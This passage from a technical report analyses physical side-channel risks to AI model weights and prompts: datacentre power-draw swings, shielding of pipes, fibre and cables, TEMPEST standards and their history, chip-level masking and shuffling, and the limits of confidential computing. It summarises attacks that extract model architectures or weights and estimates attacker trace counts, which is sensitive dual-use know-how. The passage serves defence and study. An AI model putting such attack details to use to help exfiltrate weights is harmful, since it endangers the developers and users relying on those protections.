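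That gap covers much of the signal that Maia and colleagues used, since they sampled the current 47,000 times a second and so captured variations up to about 23 kHz. But they measured between the power supply and the card. Between the mains and the chip, power passes through rectifiers or backup supplies, server power supplies and small converters beside the chip (*From Grid to Chip*, 2026). These smooth out most of the fast changes. A graphics processor can change its power within microseconds, but a server's power supply holds its input current steady for one or two mains cycles. As a result, a whole facility takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change its power draw (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, 2026).

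Slower changes in power draw get through. During training, thousands of accelerators work on separate pieces of data, then stop to combine their results before the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip can run near its maximum power while computing and near idle while exchanging results. Because all the chips do this together, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of the energy in these swings is between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so a cycle lasts between a third of a second and five seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power part of some cycles.

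Power companies have already recorded these patterns without looking for secrets. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz in a year of measurements from its network. Cheerla and Yogarathnam recount that computers working in a regular rhythm caused it, although it first looked like a stability problem. Another utility, Southern Company, now limits how much a facility's power may vary to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz. Utilities have a legitimate reason to measure these variations, so an AI company cannot expect to keep them entirely private.

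### What slow signals reveal

Someone monitoring the power feed can tell when a large training run starts, pauses and ends, and roughly how long each step takes. The pattern also shows that the facility is training a model rather than serving users, because inference does not create similar swings, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A competitor or foreign government might value this information. But step length depends on model size, the amount of data per step, the number of chips and network speed, so step length alone does not reveal any of them.

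Grid measurements can also be misleading. A sudden drop in power can look identical from outside whether a job has stopped or the facility has switched to its backup supply. At a Meta facility, an interaction between the power supplies and the building's electrical network produced components at 49 and 71 Hz, the same frequencies that an 11 Hz variation in workload would produce.

Nobody has shown publicly that such slow signals reveal weights, and there is a strong reason to doubt that they could. A channel of bandwidth B can carry at most

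B × log₂(1 + SNR)

bits per second. If the feed carries variations up to 20 Hz, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a generous 1,000, the limit is about 200 bits per second. The 400-gigabyte model in the earlier TPU example contains 3.2 trillion bits, so copying it at that rate would take about 500 years, even if the power draw described nothing except the weights. Recording many racks' feeds separately would raise the limit, but the total power of a rack says very little about individual weights.

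The same channel could leak a smaller secret, such as an architecture or a short prompt, in under a minute, since these may amount to a few thousand bits or less. An attacker would still have to find those bits in the combined power draw of thousands of chips, after the power supplies had blurred together the signals from individual layers.

### Smoothing the swings

Datacentre operators are trying to reduce the swings in power draw because they can damage generators and disturb the grid. One way is to give the chips extra work whenever they would otherwise be idle. Choukse and colleagues built a program that does this, called Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5 per cent but used energy on unneeded calculations. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program completely removed the pulses from a large training cluster's power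 draw.

Hardware can smooth some of the changes in power draw. Nvidia has added settings to its GB200 chips that limit how fast their power changes and keep it above a chosen minimum. Its newer GB300 racks also store energy, as Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) combine a filter with energy storage in each rack, so the training software needs no changes. They tested the design on a 10-kilowatt prototype, which handles much less power than a modern AI rack uses.

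Energy storage can hide changes in power demand that last seconds far more easily than those that last hours. Suppose a cluster's demand alternates between 40 and 100 megawatts, spending 1.25 seconds at each level. To hold the supply at 70 megawatts, storage must absorb or deliver 30 megawatts for 1.25 seconds, which is about 10 kilowatt-hours. Hiding a one-hour pause at 40 megawatts would take 30,000 kilowatt-hours. Supercapacitors suit the brief swings, which need a lot of power but little energy. Batteries are better for longer swings, though *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that repeated charging wears them out. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of the smoothing hardware built into some newer Nvidia racks at one to two years.

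Smoothing that satisfies a utility may do little for secrecy. In the same example, the main component of the swing has an amplitude of about 38 megawatts. Reducing it to Southern Company's 10-megawatt limit would weaken it by only about 12 dB, and an observer could still easily time each step. The storage also has to be between the accelerator and any point where someone might measure the feed. Batteries in a separate building smooth the load on the grid, but the cable between the buildings still carries the full pattern.

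Unlike storage, extra work on the chip also changes the fields close to it. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated work alongside a network and found that their attack's accuracy fell below 50 per cent once that work used 45 to 50 per cent of the card's capacity. A program that only fills idle gaps would not provide the same protection, because it stops when the real computation resumes.

### Fibre, pipes and copper links

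Optical fibre solves most of the problem for data. Glass does not conduct, so a fibre cannot pick up the electromagnetic field inside the shield and carry it out as a current. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Demountable Type* (2011), from the US Navy's engineering command, NAVFAC, accepts fibre as an effective way to carry data across a shield without a filter. USACE also recommends fibre for fire alarms, because some alarm systems register a filter's leakage current as a fault.

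The fibre still needs a hole, which builders line with a narrow metal tube to form a waveguide below cut-off. A round tube 6 millimetres wide has a cut-off of about 29 GHz when filled with air, and still about 15 GHz if filled completely with glass. Well below cut-off, the loss is about 32 dB for each tube diameter of length, so 3 centimetres of this tube provides about 160 dB. Many fibre cables contain steel wires for strength or a metal sheath against rodents. This metal has to stop at the wall because the tube, like the cells of an air vent, must have no conductor running through it.

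A metal coolant pipe can carry current out through the shield like a thick wire unless it is joined to the wall all the way round. With a continuous weld, current on the pipe's outer surface flows onto the inside of the wall instead of following the pipe out. USACE requires this weld or a brazed joint, and tells builders to switch from plastic pipe or hose to metal pipe before the line crosses the shield.

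The space inside the pipe is a waveguide too. For shielding up to 1 GHz, USACE allows a pipe up to 100 millimetres wide if the metal section is at least five diameters long. A 100-millimetre pipe filled with air has a cut-off of 1.8 GHz, but radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.2 GHz. Above that, waves can travel through the water and escape where the metal pipe meets a rubber hose. Water absorbs roughly 2 dB per centimetre at 2.5 GHz, but only a few dB per metre at 0.3 GHz. A liquid-cooled rack may therefore need several narrow pipes instead of one wide one, or a metal honeycomb inside the pipe, and either would require more pumping.

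Copper data links are harder to protect because the data and the leakage occupy the same frequencies. A filter that let a fast link work would also pass a chip's clock signal at 2.5 GHz. Designers can convert the link to fibre at the wall or put both racks inside one shield. They can also join the cable's own shield to both cases around its full circumference, which makes the cable part of the enclosure. In the earlier example of a 2-metre cable, the current on the outside of the shield was 74 dB smaller than the signal. A thousand such cables carrying unrelated data would leak about 30 dB more than one.

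### Grounding

Earthing an enclosure does little to improve its shielding at radio frequencies. A 10-metre earth wire has an inductance of roughly 10 microhenries, so its impedance is about 60 ohms at 1 MHz. At 7.5 MHz, the wire is a quarter of a wavelength long and makes a good antenna.

The earth connection is mainly for safety. At 277 volts and 60 Hz, each 10-microfarad filter capacitor passes about 1 ampere into the enclosure wall, even when the computers are off. These currents largely cancel in a balanced three-phase supply, but not if one phase fails. Without an earth connection, the enclosure could then reach a dangerous voltage.

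Small leaks in a shield create voltages on its outer surface, which can drive current along any metal attached to the shield. NAVFAC therefore has builders insulate the enclosure from the building and connect it to earth at a single point. A metal conduit leaving a TEMPEST shield would provide a second connection to earth, so it needs a non-metallic section at least 150 millimetres long, starting within 50 millimetres of the wall.

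Earthing an enclosure at a single point is compatible with connecting a cable's shield at both ends, because the two rules deal with different currents. Connecting both ends keeps the signal's return current inside the cable, while a single earth point limits stray currents outside the enclosure. The single-point rule is harder to apply on a large scale. USACE provides an earthing stud only for enclosures under 100 square metres, and in an ordinary datacentre the racks, pipes and cable trays connect to the building's metalwork in many places.

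## What TEMPEST standards require

TEMPEST rules set out when a government should protect secrets with shielded rooms, filters and shielded cables, and when it can rely on distance instead. They grew out of an accidental discovery at a Bell Telephone laboratory during the Second World War.

### From teletypes to screens

During World War II, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with a Bell device called the 131-B2 mixer. A researcher testing one saw a spike on an oscilloscope across the laboratory each time the mixer stepped. The spikes revealed the message the machine was encrypting.

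Bell told the Army's Signal Corps about the spikes. The Corps doubted that anyone could exploit them in practice and asked for proof. According to the NSA's *TEMPEST*, a 1972 internal history declassified in 2007, Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps encryption centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

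Bell then built a mixer with shielding and filters, but had to enclose almost the entire machine to contain the signals. The enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to maintain and operate. The Signal Corps rejected the mixer and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their equipment. Shielding an accelerator also makes it harder to cool, and accelerators produce far more heat.

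The government seems to have forgotten the problem after the war. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it in the same model of mixer and read plain text from a signal line a quarter mile away. Filters dealt fairly well with conducted leakage but did nothing about radiated leakage. New orders therefore required signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once, or obtain a waiver. The NSA history calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain.

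Every other cipher machine the NSA examined also leaked. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving, much as an accelerator's power draw varies with the number of circuits switching. Engineers tried operating all of a teletype's relays at once, which produced one spike per character instead of five. But the size of the spike still depended on the character, so analysts could quickly identify the character from it.

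A 1981 US policy made the head of each federal agency responsible for managing these risks, including at its contractors, with guidance from the NSA. The subject reached a wider public in 1985, when Wim van Eck showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a modified television set could reproduce the contents of a computer screen from a distance. Van Eck worked for the laboratories of the Dutch postal and telephone company and did this without the resources of an intelligence agency.

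### The link with coaxial cable

TEMPEST standards and coaxial cable depend on the same physics, and Bell Labs worked on both the cable and the leaking mixer, but no public document shows that the standards descend from the cable. The NSA history traces the standards to the discovery of leaks, and the released parts do not mention coaxial cable. Schelkunoff had published the Bell Labs theory of cable shields about a decade before the discovery, and the engineers who enclosed the mixer may have used it.

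NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a later TEMPEST document from the US government committee that then set security rules for classified systems, recommends against using a cable's shield as the signal's return path. Coaxial cable uses its shield this way. For the most closely held intelligence, the guidance allows coaxial cable only if it has a separate, insulated shield around it.

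Transfer impedance may explain this rule. When a shield carries the return current, a little of the signal appears on its outside, and a separate outer shield has to contain only that leakage.

### The four measures

*Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memo, lists four ways the US government has tried to prevent such leaks since the war: distance, shielding, noise masking and filtering.

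Distance means controlling the area around the equipment so that nobody can place a receiver close enough to pick up the leakage. Shielding blocks radiated leakage with metal around a device, a cable or a room. Noise masking hides one signal among many, which was the purpose of running ten teletypes. The memo describes filtering as adding information to an emanation or removing it. The NSA history, like engineers, uses the word more narrowly, for blocking conducted leakage on power and signal lines.

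Noise masking protects a message well if it is sent only once. If ten similar teletypes are typing unrelated messages, the signal from one is about 9.5 dB weaker than the combined signal of the other nine, which may be enough to spoil a single recording. But if that teletype repeated its message, the earlier formula for traces suggests that an attacker could recover it from roughly 180 recordings, and a neural network uses its weights that many times in a few seconds.

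### Red and black

TEMPEST guidance divides equipment and wiring into red, which handles unencrypted secrets, and black, which handles only encrypted or public information. Red/black separation keeps the two apart because a black cable that runs beside a red one can pick up its signal. Black lines, such as telephone and network cables, often leave the building and can carry that signal out.

Part of this separation is electrical. A wire from a red device may lead only to another red device, unless the data is encrypted first. The rest is physical distance, and NSTISSC recommends keeping red equipment between 50 centimetres and 1 metre from black lines that leave the controlled area, depending on how strongly the equipment radiates. Red and black cables should be at least 5 centimetres apart, or 15 if they run side by side for more than 30 metres, and they should not share a duct. Water pipes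 and air ducts also count as possible conductors, and are usually fitted with a non-conducting section at the boundary.

These rules are looser for optical fibre. Red and black fibres can share a duct if they are in separate cables that contain no metal. Where a signal has to cross from red wiring to black, designers can use an optical isolator, which turns the signal into light and back. The isolator can reduce unwanted signals by more than 120 dB at frequencies up to 10 GHz.

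For ordinary shielded cables, the guidance largely agrees with the measurements described earlier. The recommended connection joins a copper braid to the metalwork around its full circumference at both ends. According to the guidance, a long pigtail can completely cancel the shielding at some frequencies. If connecting both ends causes unwanted currents, the installer should consider connecting only one end or switching to fibre. The recommended braid covers 85 to 90 per cent of the cable. Oakley found that the transfer impedance of single braids with this coverage eventually rises with frequency, so they suit the data lines of 1995 better than an accelerator's gigahertz links.

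The exemption from power-line filters is poorly suited to AI hardware. NSTISSC does not require these filters if a facility's transformer is inside the controlled area and supplies an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes, presumably because the combined current of so much equipment hides the signal from any one device. About 125 accelerators using 800 watts each would reach that threshold, so almost any AI datacentre with its own transformer would be exempt. But during training, thousands of accelerators start and stop together, so adding more of them strengthens the pattern on the power line.

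### Trading distance for shielding

The more strongly a device radiates, the farther it must be from any eavesdropper. NATO's SDIP-27 standard sorts equipment into three levels on this basis, and the United States has three corresponding levels. A related standard, SDIP-28, sorts rooms and buildings into zones according to how much they and the land around them weaken a signal.

The table shows the distance on which each level is based. The last column assumes that field strength is inversely proportional to distance, as it is in the far field, so the loss between 1 metre and r metres is 20 log₁₀ r dB.

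| NATO level | US level | NATO zone | Closest assumed observer | Loss compared with 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 0 | 1 metre, such as the next room | 0 dB |
| B | II | 1 | 20 metres | 26 dB |
| C | III | 2 | 100 metres | 40 dB |

A Level B device in a room where someone could listen from a metre away would therefore need about 26 dB of extra shielding to be as safe as intended. The shielding can come from the device's case, a metal enclosure or the building. A wall that weakens signals by 26 dB can move a room beside a public street from Zone 0 to Zone 1.

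At low frequencies, distance helps more than the table suggests. *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues, 2025) puts the edge of the near field at about a sixth of a wavelength, which is 4.8 metres at 10 MHz. If the magnetic field of a small loop falls as the inverse cube of distance up to that point and as the inverse of distance beyond it, the field is about 53 dB weaker at 20 metres than at 1 metre.

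A building's zone has to be measured, because walls vary and some barely weaken a signal, as ModelSpy's results through concrete showed. The American procedure compares signals that pass through the building with signals sent 20 metres across an open field, at frequencies from 10 MHz to 1 GHz. Many accelerators have clocks faster than 1 GHz, so the measured zone does not show how well the building would contain their clock signals.

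Under the 1995 guidance, the amount of "inspectable space" around the equipment can replace a measured zone. This is the space where eavesdropping is impractical, or where the authorities have the legal power to find and remove a listening device. The guidance gives recommendations for nine combinations of equipment and space, and warns that three of them may be hazardous because the equipment radiates too strongly for the space available.

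Ordinary commercial equipment belongs in the least protected of the three equipment groups. Even this group carries no warning when there is more than 100 metres of inspectable space, although the rules on separating red and black lines still apply. By this standard, a datacentre on a large, well-guarded site could use unmodified servers without a shielded room.

### Secure rooms

Where distance is not enough, a government can shield the whole room. The best-known American specification is NSA 94-106, *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). It calls for isolation of at least 100 dB on power lines from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. That range includes 1 to 14 kHz, for which the US Army Corps of Engineers' recommendation sets no minimum, but it does not include the slow swings in power during training, most of which are below 3 Hz.

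According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, rooms that meet this specification have shielding on all six sides, special doors, and treatment for everything that passes through the walls. Manufacturers often build them from modular panels that provide 100 dB of attenuation at frequencies up to 10 GHz.

Before the government accepts a room, the builder has to test around its door, air ducts, filters and accessible joints. The lowest result is the rating for the whole room. The builder must also guarantee the shielding for five years without retightening bolts or other major maintenance. This is hard for bolted rooms to achieve, since they deteriorate even in a laboratory.

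NSA 94-106, which replaced NSA 65-6, also requires no tests between 1 and 10 GHz, but it allows the government to ask for tests at other frequencies. A buyer who wanted to protect accelerators would need to use that option.

Most secure rooms do not have to meet this specification. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms in which US agencies and contractors handle their most closely held intelligence. SCIFs often rely on their distance from the edge of the site, and a room can meet ICD 705 without blocking radio signals.

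A government specialist may ask for shielding, filters or a radio-proof door in a particular SCIF. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, a room with these additions still needs substantial design changes to meet NSA 94-106. A company that advertises a "SCIF-grade" datacentre may therefore be promising good locks, alarms and guards but very little shielding.

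### What stays secret

The emission limits in the TEMPEST standards are not public. The American limits come from a laboratory test standard, NSTISSC's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), which the government classified as Confidential and later released with the limits and test procedures blacked out. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, is also classified. Anecdotal evidence suggests that the limits are several orders of magnitude stricter than those for ordinary electronics, but nobody can check this from public documents.

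Civilian emission limits are a poor substitute for TEMPEST standards because they are meant to prevent interference with radios and other devices, so they cover only the strength of an emission. A TEMPEST test also covers whether someone could recover data from it. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues note that a device can meet the civilian limits and still leak, because even a weak emission may correlate closely with the data. Certification for radio interference is therefore not evidence that an accelerator's weights are safe, and a company without access to the classified standards cannot work out how far its hardware is from meeting Level A.

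### Who has to follow the rules

Even government secrets do not automatically require TEMPEST countermeasures. NSTISSC's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993) requires a specialist government employee to review certain facilities and recommend the cheapest measures that would keep the leakage within the inspectable space. The review may conclude that none are necessary. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a US defence checklist from June 2026, requires inspectors to consider TEMPEST at every site outside the continental United States but only at selected sites within it.

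Cost is one reason for this restraint. In the Department of Defense memo *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (1984), a senior official complained that contractors' measures often went far beyond national policy and were adding unwarranted costs to defence programmes.

Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform policy for reducing TEMPEST risks across the federal government. They relied on unclassified sources, so a classified policy could still exist. The defence checklist still cites a 2004 national policy on compromising emanations. The main federal catalogue of security controls also includes a control for following national emissions policy. But according to CSF Tools' *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures*, this control is not in any of the baselines, the standard sets of controls that agencies start from.

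FIPS 140, the US security standard for encryption products, is used well beyond government. The memo also found that the 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, discussed TEMPEST attacks and recommended shielding against them, but the 2019 version, FIPS 140-3, does not mention TEMPEST. A datacentre operator who buys approved encryption hardware today therefore cannot assume that anyone has tested it for this kind of leakage.

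Jaikaran and Benson suggest that cloud computing already provides some protection as a side benefit, because datacentres are set apart from their surroundings and run many machines at once. This is reasonable for a datacentre with thousands of customers doing unrelated work, but less convincing for AI, because hundreds of accelerators in one building may run copies of the same model. Their signals then depend on the same weights and do not act purely as noise for one another. Noise from distant racks also does little to hide an accelerator from a sensor placed beside it.

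The memo also says that ordinary hacking works so well that spies rarely need to collect data indirectly, and gives this as a reason not to spend too much on TEMPEST. The exception is a spy who wants to avoid detection, because a passive receiver leaves no trace on the network. In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the subject for the first time since 1986. Their letter, Wyden (2026), asks about the threat to private companies as well as the government, and warns that foreign adversaries could use these methods to steal important technology.

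### Text, screens and weights

The unclassified parts of the 1993 instruction require reviewers to estimate the volume of secret information by counting "pages, messages, screens, etc.", and to consider whether its value is short-term or long-term. The NSA history also includes cipher keys among the secrets to protect, and describes their loss as the worst outcome.

These categories fit an accelerator's activations quite well, because a user's prompt and the model's answer are text, and a few stolen sentences can do real harm. They fit the weights less well, because the 400-gigabyte model in the earlier example would fill about 130 million pages at 3,000 characters each, and most single pages would be worthless to a thief.

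The weights also repeat far more often than a message does. Familiar TEMPEST targets repeat too, since a screen redraws the same image dozens of times a second and cipher machines used the same key for a whole day. Averaging the repetitions helps an eavesdropper considerably. Text recovered from a screen can be badly garbled after averaging 16 images but almost perfect after 256, which take only a few seconds to record.

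Averaging N repetitions improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀ N decibels, or 24 dB for 256 images. A model that runs 100 times a second for six months uses each weight about 1.6 billion times, which would in theory give 92 dB. The classified limits may account for a repeated screen image or a daily key, but they are unlikely to account for this much repetition.

In practice an attacker would gain much less. The activations change with every run, so the attacker has to know the inputs and cannot simply average the recordings. The signal from each weight is also far weaker, because an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, whereas a screen cable carries the picture one dot at a time. A TEMPEST rating would therefore be a better guide to the safety of a user's words than to the safety of the weights. To judge the safety of the weights, a defender would also have to estimate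 how many recordings an attacker could collect.

The rules are also written for an eavesdropper outside the controlled area. NSTISSC considers a deliberate attack using instruments inside a government-controlled area unlikely, because only people with security clearances could carry it out. An AI company's datacentre may admit technicians, contractors and suppliers without such clearances. The attacks that recovered weights from graphics processors took place at the surface of the chip, where neither an inspectable space nor a shielded room protects against them.

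## Protection inside the accelerator itself

A metal enclosure does not protect against someone who holds the accelerator or has hidden a sensor beside it. Horvath and colleagues suggest countering an attacker at the chip's surface with arithmetic masking or shuffling, which change the computation so that its signals reveal less.

### Splitting each number

Arithmetic masking splits each secret value into random parts before computing. Suppose a chip uses whole numbers from 0 to 255 that wrap round, so that 256 counts as 0. To hide the weight 77, it picks a random number, say 201, and stores 201 and 132, because 201 + 132 = 333, which wraps round to 77. In the next run the parts might be 14 and 63. Each part on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so an attacker who measures a signal that depends on only one part learns nothing about the weight.

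The chip can still multiply using the two parts. If the activation is 3, they become 603 and 396, which wrap round to 91 and 140. Their sum is 231, the same as 77 × 3. If the chip also splits the activation, each multiplication becomes four, or d² with d parts. *Double Strike* (2026) accordingly describes the overhead as growing quadratically.

*BlackJack* (2023) explains that an attacker can defeat a split into d parts by analysing the signals from all d parts together. But each part adds its own noise, so the number of traces needed rises from about k/SNR to about k/SNRᵈ. At BarraCUDA's signal-to-noise ratio of −53 dB, splitting into two raises the number from about 4 million to 800 billion, which would take 250 years to record at 100 traces per second.

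Real chips may fall well short of this. If one part overwrites the other in the same register, the number of bits that change depends on both parts, and a single measurement can leak the secret again. Horvath and colleagues measured the signal from registers being overwritten, so a designer would have to control exactly where and when each part moves.

### Why networks make splitting expensive

Hardware can add and multiply numbers by working on their parts separately, but it can't compute the functions between layers that way. ReLU, for example, depends on whether a number is negative. In 8-bit arithmetic, sums wrap around at 256, and the values from 128 to 255 usually represent negative numbers. The parts 201 and 132 therefore add up to 77, while 201 and 4 add up to 205, which represents −51. A circuit that holds only the 201 can't determine the sign, and adding the parts would expose the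 number. The hardware instead has to compute the sign one bit at a time, using fresh random numbers along the way.

*MaskedNet* (2019), the first accelerator design with this protection, needed 7,248 clock cycles for a task that took 3,192 without it. Much of its extra logic went into the activation function. To save money, it used arithmetic masking for only part of the computation. *BoMaNet* (2020) extended the protection to the whole network, and *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes later versions. The table compares their overheads with those of other designs that *BlackJack* lists.

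| Protected design | Time, compared with unprotected | Circuit area, compared with unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 2.3 times | – |
| *BoMaNet* | 1.035 times | 5.9 times |
| *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* | 1.03 times | 5.4 times (logic), 6.8 times (registers) |
| Accelerator for fully connected layers | 1.4 times | 1.64 times |
| Modified RISC-V processor | 2 times | – |
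| Ordinary processor | 141 times | – |

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that what appears to be the same accelerator for fully connected layers used 5.5 times as much energy. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of chip, estimates that arithmetic masking and added noise together would add only 10 to 20 per cent to area and power. This defence has not been built, and the measured designs suggest the estimate is optimistic.

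None of these figures applies directly to a large accelerator. MaskedNet and BoMaNet ran binarised networks, whose weights and activations are single bits, so the activation function is a large share of the work. In a language model, most of the work is matrix multiplication, which splits more easily. But splitting the weights in two would double the data read from memory. In the earlier TPU example, reading the model would take 20 milliseconds per step instead of 10. Splitting only the activations avoids this, but the weights then travel from memory unprotected, and an attacker might be able to average their signals without knowing the inputs.

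Floating-point numbers are another obstacle because they round instead of wrapping around. If a weight of 0.1 is split into a random part of 1,000 and a second part of −999.9, a chip using 16-bit floating point stores the second part as −1,000, because numbers of that size are rounded to the nearest 0.5. The two parts then add up to zero, and the weight is lost. A smaller random part would preserve the weight but hide it less well.

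Designers therefore prefer whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a fixed-point design for simple networks. But converting a model to whole numbers weakens security in one respect, because it removes the rounding that Qaiss and colleagues found to be a major obstacle for attackers.

### Changing the order

Shuffling adds much less overhead. The chip does its multiplications in a new random order each time, so an attacker does not know which moment of a recording belongs to which weight. If a multiplication can fall in any of 1,000 positions, its signal appears at a given moment in only one recording out of 1,000, and an attacker who examines only that moment needs up to a million times as many recordings. If the attacker instead adds up all 1,000 positions in each recording, the sum always contains the signal,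 along with the noise of 1,000 moments, and the number of recordings needed rises by a factor of only about 1,000.

On a small ARM chip, *BlackJack*'s shuffling hardware added 0.56 per cent to the running time and 2.46 per cent to the area. Shuffling the multiplications does not hide how long the activation function takes, and that time can identify the function. A separate defence that disguises this timing added between 2.8 and 11 per cent for a layer of 4,096 units, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024). The random order must also stay secret, and *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a version of the standard shuffling algorithm that resists side-channel attacks.

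An accelerator has less room to shuffle its operations because it does thousands of multiplications at once. Horvath and colleagues encountered a mild natural form of shuffling, since a graphics processor does not always run the same piece of work in the same clock cycle. Averaging each trace over three to five neighbouring cycles made the leakage clearer. Shuffling floating-point sums also changes how they round, so the same prompt could occasionally produce a different answer.

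A defence called MACPruning reduced the overhead of protection further by accepting approximate results, but the attack in *Double Strike* broke it.

### Noise and dummy work

A chip can also carry circuits that switch at random only to add noise. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a design that uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output never settles. By the earlier formula, doubling the noise power only doubles the number of traces an attacker needs, but relatively few circuits can add a lot of noise. If the 65,536 circuits of a TPU v3 chip switch independently, about 2,550 extra circuits switching at random in unison would make the noise power 100 times as large in a recording of the whole chip. An attacker could avoid much of this noise by placing a sensor at the chip's surface away from those circuits, or could record the noise with a second sensor and subtract it.

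Balanced logic aims to remove the signal instead. It makes every operation switch the same number of bits, whatever the data, for instance by storing each bit alongside its opposite. This takes more chip area and time. The wires carrying a bit and its opposite are also in slightly different places, so a small enough sensor may still distinguish them.

Xiao and colleagues suggest two forms of noise masking against ModelSpy, an attack that reads model architectures from several metres away. The first is to jam the graphics card's emissions with a transmitter. A WiFi access point close to the card reduced the attack's accuracy, but the leakage covers the whole range from 5 to 6 GHz, so jamming it could also disrupt WiFi. A shielded room would contain the jamming, but it would already stop this attack without a jammer.

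Their other suggestion is to run dummy inferences on the same card, which slows the real ones. If dummy work takes half of the card's capacity, about the level at which Maia and colleagues' attack began to fail, each real answer costs roughly twice as much. That might be acceptable for hiding an architecture during a short, sensitive test, but it protects weights poorly because an attacker can average out the dummy work like any other noise.

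### Shields on the package

A thin metal layer over the chip can block high frequencies well. Ten micrometres of copper absorb about 67 dB at 2.565 GHz, but only 1.3 dB at 1 MHz. However, the chip's supply current has to enter from below, through hundreds or thousands of connections, and the same signals appear around the voltage regulators on the board. Filters and capacitors inside the package can smooth the fastest changes in current before they reach the board. Mohammadi and colleagues rate shielding and filtering as expensive but causing almost no loss of speed.

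Such a shield mainly helps against a sensor that someone has hidden in a server. An attacker with the chip in a laboratory can remove the shield. The Jetson Orin Nano has no metal lid, so removing its heatsink exposes the silicon. Removing the shield from a working datacentre chip unnoticed would be harder, because the chip needs cooling. Tamper sensors could further hinder an attacker by erasing the chip's encryption keys when someone opens the package.

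### The limits of confidential computing

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that isolates a customer's program from the owner of the machine. It encrypts data outside the protected area and lets the customer check that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers it on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia reports inference at up to 98 per cent of normal speed, a far smaller slowdown than arithmetic masking causes.

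A probe on an encrypted link records only ciphertext, but the encryption ends inside the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU decrypts and checks data before processing it. From then on, the transistors' switching depends on the decrypted data, as it would in any other chip.

Nvidia does not promise protection against this. The white paper covers "basic physical attacks", such as a device that taps a data link, and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Its passage on side-channel attacks deals mainly with a server's remote-management controller, not with power draw or electromagnetic fields. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the same system, excludes attacks that open the package to probe its memory or internal links. The software system in *EnclaveX* (2026) is meant to withstand an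 attacker who can probe memory, but its threat model excludes side channels.

Even the boundary for basic attacks is uncertain. Nvidia aims to stop devices that tap the main memory, but it relies on Intel or AMD processors to encrypt that memory. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that records encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. The same data can produce the same encrypted text, so the attacker can build a dictionary that matches one to the other. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations, for the same reason. Confidential computing alone therefore cannot protect a customer from whoever runs the building.

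### Power readings in software

Sometimes the attacker does not need a sensor because the computer supplies the measurements. Intel and AMD processors have an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) that lets software read how much energy they are using. After the PLATYPUS attack used RAPL to recover encryption keys, Linux restricted the readings to privileged users.

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found that programs in Docker containers, a common way of packaging cloud software, could still read them. Using 1,000 readings per second, they recovered the architectures of networks running on an ordinary processor. They recovered the structure of 1,152 architectures that were new to the attack with 99.75 per cent accuracy, using a single recording of each network.

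Docker blocked the readings by default in October 2023. The remaining routes require extra privileges or unusual settings, according to the GitHub Advisory Database. That December, GitLab Advisory Database's *containerd allows RAPL to be accessible to a container* (2023) listed the same problem in containerd, another container program. But blocking these readings is little help if an attacker can still read the processor's clock frequency, which Gao and colleagues used to achieve similar accuracy. Ordinary users could still read it on a machine without containers.

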